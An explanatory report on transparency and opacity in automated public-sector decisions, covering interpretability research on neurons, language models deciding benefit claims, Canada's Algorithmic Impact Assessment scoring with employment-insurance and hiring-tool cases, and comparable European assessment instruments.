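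Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision, also have limits. If the benefit office tells a claimant that a report 3 days late would have been acceptable, the claimant will assume that 2 days would have been too. That assumption is safe with a points table but may be false with a complex model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that counterfactuals are not informative about the model without some guarantee of stability around the case or the suggested change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adds that no method can satisfy every property one might reasonably want from them. An office that uses counterfactuals should therefore test neighbouring cases before it gives advice.

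### Reading a network from the inside

All these methods work from a model's inputs and outputs, or from small changes to them. Other researchers try to understand the network's parts, especially its neurons.

A neuron is a small unit that responds to certain patterns in its input and then adds a fixed set of numbers to the information that the model passes along. Researchers long thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead.

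In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find one of the original examples. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, suggest that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An apparent mixture is often a single concept that has grown. One neuron began by detecting "iy", and later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

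*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, offers more systematic evidence. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what neurons do. Using these, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made a neuron fire. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and a description could pass this test without being precise enough to distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from similar ones that don't.

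Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned John. They found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

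Such readings call for caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan that, without the proper statistical correction, appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper recommends testing each explanation against a specific alternative. Experiments that switch neurons off, like those of Tigges and colleagues and of Shone and Dunlap, are less prone to this mistake than descriptions alone.

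### Legible parts and the whole rule

Even if Cammarata is right that people can understand nearly every neuron, they might still not know the rule. Every part of Rotterdam's model was legible from the start. It had at most 4,500 questions, and a question such as "Is your gender female?" needs no interpretation. The reporters still had to run experiments to find out how the model treated a migrant mother, because the parts combined in so many ways.

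Language models have many more parts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect one-line description of each neuron, a person would have to read about 286,000 lines about a single token of the largest model's answer. The weak activations that these tests remove could also matter for a claim close to the threshold, because a small average rise in error can hide a few changed decisions.

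However, engineers understand large programs without reading every line by grouping parts into bigger ones, and neurons with clear functions might allow the same. Whether this works is an open question, and the percentage of neurons with clear functions can't settle it. A better test would be whether people given an account built from those neurons can predict the model's decisions on unfamiliar cases. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes the related point that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

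Legible neurons can already help an auditor find behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap do this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* by comparing a model's neurons before and after further training. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the job. An auditor of a benefit system could similarly look for neurons that respond to nationality, switch them off and see which decisions change. This would show the auditor where to look when there are too many combinations to try. Like LIME, it would provide partial functional transparency, but it would be based on what the model computes.

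### When the rule is a prompt

An office that gives decisions to a language model writes its instructions in plain words, but reading them isn't always enough to predict a decision. The benefit office might tell the model to decide from a claimant's letter whether there was a good reason for reporting late, and add that illness counts and forgetting does not. A claimant who forgot because she was ill can't work out from this prompt what the model will decide.

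Human caseworkers face the same gap, but they can agree on an answer, write it down and apply it next time. In ordinary software, a programmer has already filled the gap, and a reviewer can find the line of code that does it. A language model's answer comes from billions of weights, so a reviewer has no such line to check. The office could add a sentence about forgetful people who are ill, but other letters would raise questions that the new sentence doesn't answer.

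A more precise prompt doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the office pastes its complete points table into the prompt and asks the model to apply it. A person can understand that rule in advance, but the model may still add the points incorrectly or favour a polite letter over a rude one. Reading the prompt, like reading a specification rather than a program, shows which rule the office asked for, but functional transparency requires knowing which rule the system follows.

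The office could also ask the model for its reasons, but the reply is more text from the same weights and needs checking like any other post-hoc explanation. If the model writes that it rejected the excuse because the claimant sent no doctor's note, a caseworker can test this by adding one to the letter and running the model again. As in the experiments on Rotterdam's model, a tester could also keep the facts of a letter and change only the claimant's name or the quality of the spelling, repeating each version because the answers may vary between runs. But Braun and colleagues had a list of 315 inputs. There is no such list for a letter, so a tester may never think of the detail that matters.

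*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) applies the idea of shortest descriptions to systems that give probabilities instead of fixed answers, such as language models. If such a system matched the true probabilities perfectly, a complete and faithful explanation of it would be at least as long as the shortest description of those probabilities. For a model of everything people write, that description would be extremely long. The paper calls this bound naive because it applies only to a perfect match and shows no clear relation between the length of an explanation and how well an imperfect model predicts.

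The benefit office can limit what its language model decides instead of trying to explain everything the model can do. The model could read the documents and fill in the five yes-or-no answers, and the points table could then determine who goes to review. How the model reads a letter would remain opaque, but a claimant who sees "income reported late: yes" could compare that answer with the date on the letter and object. If the office instead used the model to produce a single risk score from the whole file, the claimant would have no such answer to check.

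## How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment scores opacity

Some governments require their departments to consider opacity before processing anyone's file, as a benefit office does when it lets a language model fill in five yes-or-no answers but not decide the claim. Departments do this by completing an impact assessment, a structured review of a system's likely effects and risks. Canada's version is a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Federal departments have had to complete it for new systems since April 2020, and the score determines how much outside review, notice and explanation a system needs.

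The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, maintains the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire. Its official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage the risks. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, divided among six areas.

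| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |

Answers about mitigation earn a separate score of up to 77 points. A department gets 15% off its raw impact score only if it earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62 or more. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels: Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26% to 50%), Level III (51% to 75%) or Level IV (above 75%).

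The levels matter because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) attaches duties to them. These are the ones that bear most on opacity:

| Level | Outside review | Notice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None | A general one for common results |
| II | At least one expert | In plain language, wherever the service is offered | With every denial of a benefit or service |
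| III | At least one expert | As for Level II, plus a public account of how the components work | As for Level II |
| IV | At least two experts | As for Level III | As for Level II |

A department can also meet the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the system may decide alone at Levels I and II.

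The assessment is itself an unusually open scoring model. Its software is open source, and the Government of Canada explains in its notes for programmers that each answer's code name ends in the number of points it carries. For example, a "Yes" with the name "item1-3" adds 3 points. A department and its critics can therefore work out in advance how many points any answer will carry.

### From a complexity score to an algorithm section

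The first design scored complexity as a separate category. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Corriveau's 2018 proposal to machine learning researchers, lists five scoring categories: the impact on people and businesses, the impact on government operations, the complexity of the system, data management, and procedural fairness. Each answer would add or remove risk in these categories. Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment at the Secretariat, called scoring the team's greatest challenge. The team had developed two scoring systems and considered neither optimal.

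The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* is an early version of the questionnaire. It had about 57 questions, and its results page showed a separate percentage for each of the five categories, so readers could easily see if, for example, a system scored low on impact and high on complexity.

The government later replaced the five scores with a single total. The online questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, was at version 0.10.0 in March 2025. The official guide from that period, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2024 edition), gives a maximum of 126 points. The algorithm section had two questions, about whether the algorithm was secret and whether it was difficult to interpret, worth 6 points together, or 4.8% of the maximum. The share is now 8.9%.

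Complexity was arguably the wrong thing to score, since an explainable boosting machine is complex but readable, and COMPAS is secret even though it may be fairly simple. The two questions in version 0.10.0 are closer to what someone affected by a decision would want to know. Merging the scores into one total is harder to defend, because a system with an opaque algorithm and low scores elsewhere can now get the same total as a readable system with slightly higher scores elsewhere.

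### The current questions about the algorithm

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the expanded section. Departments must say whether:

- the algorithm will be a trade secret
- the algorithmic process will be difficult to interpret or explain
- the algorithm follows rules taken from law, policy or human expertise, or patterns that a model found in data
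- the model is deterministic or probabilistic
- the algorithm will continue to learn while in use, and if so, whether anyone monitors the changes
- it considers protected characteristics such as race, and whether the department has checked for variables that stand in for them

They must also describe the model and explain why they chose it. The official guide lists points only for the section as a whole, and the weights of individual questions are set in the software. Because the last item in the list is about discrimination, the questions about opacity may well be worth less than the section's full 15 points.

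The question about trade secrets adds points for secrecy, but a department can still buy a secret system. The question does not specify from whom the algorithm is secret. The answer is "Yes" whether a vendor shows everything to the department and nothing to the public, or shows nothing to either. The two cases are much the same for a claimant, but in the first, someone in government could find a fault.

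The question about whether an algorithm is based on rules or on patterns in data concerns how it was made, which is a poor guide to whether people can understand it. A claimant can apply a five-line score by hand even if software derived it from old claims, while possibly nobody understands a program with thousands of hand-written rules and forgotten exceptions. The question about continued learning is more useful, because an accurate explanation of a model that keeps learning may be wrong a few months later.

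### How far opacity can raise the level

A system that gets all 15 points for its algorithm and none for anything else scores 8.9%, far below the 25% at which Level I ends. It needs another 29 points from other areas to reach Level II. The deduction for mitigation can also outweigh the algorithm section, since it takes 15 points off a raw score of 100 and more off any higher score.

There is a reasonable case for keeping this weight small. The levels are meant to reflect effects on people's rights, health and finances and on the environment, and an opaque program that assigns parking spaces to staff does little harm. On this view, opacity matters only when a decision has significant effects, which the impact section already covers.

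But if the importance of opacity depends on the stakes, adding a fixed number of points for it is a mistake. An additive score gives a hard-to-interpret model the same points for opacity whether it assigns parking spaces or refuses disability benefits. The designers could have made the effect of opacity depend on the stakes, for instance with a rule that any hard-to-interpret system that helps decide on benefits starts at Level II. This would have made the score slightly more complicated.

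### A random forest for employment insurance

A published assessment shows how much can depend on one answer. Employment insurance is Canada's benefit for people out of work. When new information arrives about someone who has received it, an officer may have to recalculate the claim. The result can be an underpayment, an overpayment or no change. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department has received about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

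To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest on its own records. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the data. The model predicts which of the three outcomes a recalculation would have. The department can then close old recalculations that the model predicts would result in "no change" and send officers the ones more likely to lead to a change. Staff check a random sample of the closed cases, and an officer does the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file.

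The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. It answered "No" when asked whether the algorithm would be a trade secret and "No" when asked whether the process would be difficult to interpret or explain, so it got 0 points for the algorithm. Its total was 30 out of 126, or 23.8%, which put the model in Level I. It also answered "No" to a mitigation question about whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required.

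These answers don't strictly contradict each other. The benefit office's five-line score would be easy to interpret even if nobody had programmed it to print reasons, because a clerk could read them off the table. No clerk could do this with a random forest. The department may have meant that its analysts can explain how random forests work in general, or which inputs tend to count most, but neither explanation would show why the department closed a particular recalculation.

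The department was also asked to describe the criteria used to evaluate client data. It wrote that it had applied a random forest model to data from its production systems, after consulting people in the program, but it didn't name any criteria.

The two algorithm questions were worth 6 points together. Each was probably worth 3, because in the same version a "Yes" to the question about public scrutiny or the one about vulnerable clients also added 3 points. The table shows what the score would have been if the department had said that the model was difficult to interpret.

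| Points for "Yes" | New total | Share of 126 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 24.6% | I |
| 2 | 32 | 25.4% | Falls between the published ranges |
| 3 | 33 | 26.2% | II |
| 6 | 36 | 28.6% | II |

So the model would probably have moved to Level II. The deduction could not have returned it to Level I, because the department had only 29 of the 46 mitigation points and needed 37 to qualify. Level II would have required a review by at least one outside expert, a plain-language public notice, documentation of the system's design, and an analysis of its effects on people of different genders and other groups.

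### The same model at a higher level

In Employment and Social Development Canada's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used version 0.9.1, the model got 27 points and was in Level II. It later got 30 points but was in Level I, because the maximum score had grown. Level II requires more than 25% of the maximum, so the old maximum must have been below 108 points.

The department also changed some of its answers. It said in the earlier assessment that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points, and in the later one that it was not. With the old answer, the later total would have been 33, enough for Level II. The department also said at first that the system replaced a human decision, and later that it supported an officer. Both assessments describe a model whose predictions allow the program to close recalculations,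 most of which no officer would then examine.

A department that cannot give reasons might point to its record of accuracy instead. According to the earlier assessment, the probability of a change is about 10%, and the model identifies claims with no change with an accuracy of 90%. If the 10% refers to all the old claims, and the 90% means that nine in ten claims labelled "no change" need none, the model does no better than closing claims at random. If the 90% means that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, its value depends on how many underpaid people's claims it also labels "no change". The department estimated that a person whose claim was wrongly labelled this way would lose $300 at the median and $900 on average.

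Such a person can get the money by asking about their file. But Level I doesn't require the department to tell people that it uses a model, and people are unlikely to question a recalculation if they don't know the department has closed it.

### A pay assistant and a hiring tool

For systems further from a boundary, the answer about interpretation does not change the level. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype assistant that helps staff with old pay cases. The assistant gathers data about a case, compares them with policies and collective agreements, and suggests what to do. It also shows the steps behind each recommendation, and a person makes the decision. The department again answered "No" to both algorithm questions.

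The assistant's raw score was 54, which the deduction reduced to 46, or 36.5% of the maximum. If it had received all 6 algorithm points, its raw score would have been 60 and its final score 51, or 40.5%, which is still in Level II. The department therefore had nothing to gain from describing the system as easy to interpret, whereas the same answer probably determined whether an outsider would review the employment-insurance model.

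The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a case in which the deduction lowered the impact level of one of the Secretariat's own projects, a pilot of Knockri, a commercial hiring tool that conducts interviews and scores the answers automatically. The raw score was 33, or 26.2%, which falls in Level II. The mitigation score was 37 out of 46, just above the 36.8 that the 80% rule requires. The deduction reduced the final score to 28, or 22.2%, which falls in Level I. With one mitigation point fewer, Knockri would have stayed in Level II and the Secretariat would have needed an outside review.

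Level I may have been a fair result given the pilot's safeguards. The Secretariat intended to review all candidates whatever their scores, candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead, and researchers were to compare the scores with human ratings where feasible. But the deduction doesn't depend on safeguards of this kind. In version 0.10.0, a department earned one mitigation point for consulting colleagues in government and another for a privacy assessment, neither of which makes an algorithm easier to understand. Under the current rules, a department can miss 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still get the full deduction, so a system that can't give reasons may qualify.

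### Which kinds of transparency the questions cover

Questions about opacity are scattered across the questionnaire, and Creel's three kinds of transparency help show what they cover. The table gives the 2025 wording, shortened.

| Kind | Questions | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Is the process difficult to interpret? Does the algorithm keep learning? | Algorithm |
| Functional | What criteria does the system use to evaluate client data? | Impact |
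| Functional | Can the system produce reasons? | Mitigation |
| Structural | Is the system open source, custom built or bought off the shelf? | System |
| Structural | Is every key decision point in the system's logic linked to a law, policy or procedure? | Mitigation |
| Run | Does the audit trail capture every decision, the key decision points and the system version? | Mitigation |
| Run | Does the department log changes to the system and cases where staff override it? | Mitigation |

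The question about trade secrets could belong in either of the first two groups, depending on whether the vendor withholds the rule or the code.

The algorithm section covers only functional transparency in any depth, and even then it has no question about reasons. That question appears only under mitigation, so a department whose system can't give reasons misses some mitigation credit but gets no risk points. The employment-insurance assessment recorded an algorithm with no problems, which it could not have done if being unable to produce reasons counted as a risk.

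The questions barely cover structural transparency. A department doesn't have to say whether anyone has reviewed the code or compared it with the rule. The question about linking decision points to the law comes closest, since someone would have to go through the program's logic to answer "Yes" honestly. Catala makes a similar link by placing each piece of code beside a passage of law. The employment-insurance department answered "No" to that question. A random forest's branches come from patterns in old data, and there is usually no legal provision to link them to.

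Run transparency has the most questions, and the employment-insurance model scored well on them. The department earned 10 points for recording who had authority, what the system recommended, its decision points, its version and the changes made to it. The department could keep these records and still be unable to give reasons, because a log of every branch that a claim took through every tree would not help a claimant understand the decision.

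None of these questions directly covers whether the department keeps the input data as they were on the day of the decision. An auditor would need those data to replay the decision. The fictional benefit office could truthfully answer "Yes" to every question and still be unable to discover that last year's records had failed to load.

### When the department doesn't know the answer

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves. The guide recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, requires departments to consult their lawyers, and warns them to be ready to provide evidence on request. It also tells them to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know an answer.

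The instruction to answer "No" when unsure is strict for mitigation questions. A department that doesn't know whether its audit trail records the system version gets no credit for it. For risk questions, the same instruction can lower the score of an opaque system. Suppose a department buys a system from a vendor that won't describe the model. The department doesn't know whether the process is difficult to interpret, so it answers "No" and gets 0 points. If the vendor had described a neural network with millions of weights, the department would have answered "Yes" and got a higher score.

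The question about trade secrets might catch this case if the department treats the vendor's silence as secrecy. A better remedy would be to give unknown answers about risk the highest score. The 2025 wording already includes an "Unsure" option for some questions about data, such as whether the training data contain biases, and a department that chooses it has to explain why. The question about interpretation still has only "Yes" and "No" as options.

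Even confident answers can contradict each other. In its later assessment, the employment-insurance department said that the model interfaces with other IT systems, which added 4 risk points. It also said that it uses the information in a closed system with no connections to any other system, which earned a mitigation point. Anyone can spot this contradiction because departments must publish their results on a government website. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) mentions assessments by the employment and transportation agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. But publication helps only if someone reads the results closely, and even a close reader who has no access to the model can't detect a mistake that is consistent across the answers.

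### What peer review can correct

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to first check the department's answers against the available information and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. The guide suggests that departments provide the model's type and settings, audit trails and source code, so a reviewer could examine all three kinds of transparency. A reviewer would probably question an assessment that combined "random forest", "not difficult to interpret" and "no reasons".

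But the review is required only at Level II and above, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the review that would have found the error. The Secretariat could address this by reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments, as the benefit office does with low-scoring claims. It could also require a review whenever changing one answer would change the level, a rule that would have covered both the employment-insurance model and Knockri.

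Reviewers also depend on the department. It selects them, may pay them, and can publish a summary instead of the full review, though it has to consult them about the summary. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", but they don't have to reproduce its outputs. The guide tells departments to check for conflicts of interest and recommends reviewers from outside the department. Some departments publicize their reviews. For example, the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes "Peer Review" among the keywords for an assessment of facial recognition for passports, released in August 2025.

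### Duties that apply at every level

Some requirements of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* protect people regardless of a system's score. The department must tell clients how they can challenge a decision, document the decisions its system makes, and update the assessment when the system changes. A later version of the Directive adds regular scheduled reviews.

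Every level requires an explanation, but the required content varies. In 2021 a department with a Level I system could meet this requirement with a page of frequently asked questions. By version 0.10.0 the published explanation had to cover the system's role, its input data, the criteria for evaluating that data, its output and the principal factors behind a decision. The employment-insurance assessment describes the role and the output clearly but gives neither the criteria nor the principal factors. Moving to Level II might not have helped an underpaid claimant much. A department must then explain an individual decision when it denies a benefit, but it could argue that closing a recalculation leaves the benefit unchanged and so denies nothing.

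The access duties deal with trade secrets more effectively than the scored question does. Under the 2021 text, a department that uses proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version. The government must also retain the right to examine and test the system for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outside experts do so. A vendor can therefore keep its algorithm from the public, but not from an official investigation, and a claimant gets no right to see it.

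The Directive makes publication the default for custom code that the government owns, whereas in Spain Civio had to sue for the code of BOSCO. It makes exceptions for highly classified data, anything that the Access to Information Act would exempt, and cases exempted by the government's chief information officer. The Directive defines source code as a human-readable program in its original programming language. That covers the script that trained the employment-insurance model, but arguably not the trained forest, a file of branches and cut-offs that the script produced. A department could therefore publish all of its source code without disclosing the rule that sorts the claims.

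## How other impact assessments ask about complexity and opacity

Canada's questionnaire adds points for an opaque algorithm. Comparable European instruments mostly ask a public body to describe its system in writing, and their authors disagree on whether to ask about complexity at all.

*Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* (Loi, Mätzener and colleagues, 2021) sets out a two-stage tool, which the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published after a study for the canton of Zurich. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) are a draft law that any parliament could adopt. Utrecht University wrote a human rights assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, and *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) is the second version. The EU's AI Act will require documentation,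 instructions and an impact assessment for high-risk systems under Articles 11, 13 and 27.

The table sorts their main questions and demands by kind of transparency. The Dutch row follows the 2021 version.

| Instrument | Functional | Structural | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch tool | Does the system use criteria that experts normally consider? Does it keep updating? | Does it rely on infrastructure the authority can't fully access? | Can people learn the system's output and challenge it? |
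| Model Rules | Is the algorithm secret? What is its general logic? | How do the software components fit together? How can people get access to the code? | Can the authority trace which rules and data led to a decision? |
| Dutch assessment | Does the algorithm learn? Is it clear what it does, and can the organisation explain it? | If a supplier built it, who owns and manages it? | What means exist for auditing it? |
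| AI Act | What is the general logic, and how much do the parameters matter? | How do the components fit together? | How can the user collect and interpret the logs? |

### One warning sign instead of a total

An authority answers the 19 questions in AlgorithmWatch's first checklist while it is still planning a system. If it finds even one warning sign, it must write a transparency report, and each sign determines which questions it must answer in that report. Otherwise, it only has to keep its checklist answers.

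Loi and colleagues chose this design because they distrust risk scores. They object that Canada's Directive gives no criteria for distinguishing "little", "moderate", "high" and "very high" impact, and they make a similar objection to New Zealand's risk tool. They also argue that the officials who assign ratings will probably play down the risk if a high rating means burdensome paperwork for them, and may exaggerate it to protect themselves from blame if somebody else has to do the paperwork.

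A checklist has the first of these problems too, since every warning sign means more writing. But a single doubtful answer matters less. Canada's employment department said that its random forest was not difficult to interpret, and the model probably avoided an outside review because of this answer. Under AlgorithmWatch's tool, the department would still have had to write a report, because the model affects decisions about individuals. It would also have had to describe how it explains the model's outputs, which the checklist requires for any system with a statistical model of human behaviour or personal characteristics.

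The question about statistical models is mainly meant to detect discrimination. A learning algorithm can find stand-ins for gender or ethnicity even when the data leave them out. The question separates systems by how they use data about people rather than by how hard they are to understand. A five-line score would count as a warning sign if it were learned from old claims, but might not if experienced staff had chosen the same five lines.

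### Different treatment on different days

Another question is whether the system is adaptive, meaning that it changes its parameters as it encounters new cases. Suppose the fictional benefit office lets its scoring program update its own weights every night. On Monday, a claimant gets 3 points for an earlier overpayment and 2 for a late income report, and the total of 5 sends the claim to review. That night the program lowers the weight of a late report to 1. On Tuesday, a second claimant with the same answers gets 4 points and is paid. The program applied its current rule correctly both times, but the first claimant has to wait only because the claim was scored a day earlier.

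Loi and colleagues call this a risk to procedural regularity and warn that it may violate people's right to equal treatment. They acknowledge in a footnote that updating can also make a system fairer. For example, a model trained on old data might overestimate how much more men earn than women, and new data would correct this. The tool therefore allows adaptive systems but requires the authority to address this risk in its report.

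An office could overlook the same problem if it retrains its model once a year, as Rotterdam did with its welfare-fraud model. Two people with identical files could get different scores if one is scored before the retraining and the other after, but staff might say the system is not adaptive because it doesn't change by itself. Asking how often the rule changes, and whether the office records the version used for each decision, would cover both cases.

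### A question about complexity that measures unfamiliarity

The AlgorithmWatch checklist also has a question, labelled "complexity risk", about whether the system relies on parameters, features, factors or decision criteria that most experts in the field don't normally consider. The question is useful, but it concerns unfamiliarity more than complexity. If the benefit office added 2 points for every claim filed on a Tuesday, the rule would still be simple, but no caseworker would recognise the criterion. For a neural network that used only the office's five familiar features, the answer might be no, even if nobody could say how the network combined them.

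The label makes more sense in the context of the checklist, where the question belongs to a group about autonomy. This group covers whether staff understand a system well enough to use it as an aid instead of simply following its outputs. The next question, on "ignorance risk", is whether employees lack the competence to criticise and overrule the system's judgements. The office's neural network should trigger that question. An authority that identifies a complexity risk must state its goals for explainability, describe how it explains individual outputs to staff and to the people affected, and say whether it monitors the system.

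Loi and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imaginary Swiss version of COMPAS that advises judges on parole. According to their example report, judges know which features the program uses but not its formula or weights, which are a trade secret. Nobody is responsible for answering prisoners' doubts, nobody monitors the program's performance, and prisoners can't challenge its predictions. The example is deliberately imperfect because a report is supposed to describe a system honestly, including its faults. The tool recommends reconsidering a project when the report reveals serious inadequacies, but it can't stop the canton from using the program.

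On 16 December 2025, AlgorithmWatch announced on the web page for its *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* that it had revised the tool. *Using AI responsibly* presents the new version, which is for companies as well as authorities and keeps the two stages. The report now follows three steps: defining goals, measuring performance and assigning responsibilities, and declaring results. Explanations appear in the accompanying recommendations, under which people should know when a system affects them and have a right to learn how it reached its output.

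### Why complexity is a poor stand-in for opacity

The Model Rules considered complexity as a criterion but rejected it after AI experts pointed out that the term lacked a definition. Two models from earlier examples show the difficulty. An additive score with 30 features has 30 weights, while the benefit office's model with two small trees has eight lines. The score is more complex if complexity is measured by length, but the two-tree model is more complex if it is measured by interactions, because the effect of a second job depends on the claimant's other answers.

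Even an agreed measure of complexity would give the wrong answer about how opaque some systems are. Suppose the benefit office keeps its five-line table secret, refuses access to the code and stores only its final decisions. The system is very simple, but a claimant can't find out the rule, how the code applies it or how the system processed their claim. COMPAS may be a real example of a simple but secret score.

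Suppose a ministry runs a program with thousands of rules about family benefits. The code is written in Catala, alongside the law, and the program logs the rules and data it used for every decision. The program is so complex that few people could keep all of it in mind, but people can still get answers to most of the questions they are likely to ask. A caseworker could look up which rule reduced a family's payment, and a lawyer could check that rule against the statute.

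Documentation works so well here because people wrote the rules and can state them. Equally careful documentation of a neural network might not reveal its rule. Complexity is therefore a reasonable warning sign that a learned model may lack functional transparency, but a much weaker guide to whether anyone has checked the code or kept the logs.

The Model Rules use two criteria, transparency and explainability, instead of complexity. In the Rules, transparency means making the system's logic visible, for instance by publishing the source code, which covers parts of Creel's functional and structural transparency. Explainability means that somebody can explain individual decisions in a meaningful way, ideally so that the people concerned understand the reasons. The secret five-line score fails the transparency criterion, and the network fails the explainability criterion.

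An authority can still overestimate its ability to explain its decisions, so the longer of the two questionnaires in the Model Rules also asks whether it continuously surveys people to find out if they understand the decisions. This is better than relying on the opinion of staff, but Baer and colleagues found that people can be wrong about their own understanding. The authority would learn more by asking claimants to predict what would happen if one of their answers changed.

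### Points for secrecy in the Model Rules

Under the Model Rules, a legislature lists some systems that always need an impact assessment and others that never do. For any other system, the authority fills in a screening questionnaire modelled on Canada's. The total score determines whether the risk is low, substantial or high, and no assessment is necessary if it is low.

The drafters wrote only sample questions, one of which asks whether the algorithm will be a trade secret. "Yes" has a risk value of "1 or higher" and "No" has 0. Other sample questions add at least 3 points if a decision's effects are irreversible, subtract 1 if the authority has consulted affected communities about its definition of fairness, and subtract 10 if another authority has already assessed the same system.

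With the lowest of these values, a secret algorithm whose decisions are irreversible gets 4 points. The consultation and the earlier assessment would reduce the total to −7. The drafters say that the reduction for an earlier assessment should depend on the maximum score, so a real questionnaire might subtract fewer points. They reason that a system poses less risk once it is in wide use. This may be true of well-understood faults, but a fault that the first authority missed would affect people in every office that relied on its assessment. The system may also do worse in a new place, as Watson for Oncology did.

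The drafters also suggest rather high values for questions about discrimination, and lower values for questions about transparency measures that mainly help experts and are "not very relevant for the public". This ranking seems right if the aim is to help claimants directly, since few of them would read source code. But experts can use the code on claimants' behalf, as Civio wanted to do with BOSCO's source code.

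A low value could also keep experts from examining the systems they most need to see. The Model Rules give an expert board access to the code only for high-risk systems. If missing code adds few points to the screening score, the system may never score high enough for the board to examine it.

The drafters left the full set of weights to governments because they lacked "the technical expertise and political legitimacy" to choose them. They also say they had no practical experience with AI in the public sector, and they advise governments to consult people who have it. Their caution is justified, because experts can estimate how often secrecy conceals faults but have no special authority to decide how to weigh a family's privacy against faster payments. A parliament that adopted the Model Rules would have to make these choices in public, which is better than hiding them in software.

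### AI Act duties that don't apply yet

The AI Act's bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Articles 11, 13 and 27 were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's guide, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. An office that uses AI in December 2026 to decide on benefits therefore has no duty under these three articles at that time.

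Article 11 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to write technical documentation before selling a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. Under an annex, the documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise, the relevance of the different parameters, and how the software components work together. This covers a good deal of functional and structural transparency, but the documentation is for the authorities that enforce the Act, and Article 11 gives a claimant no right to see it.

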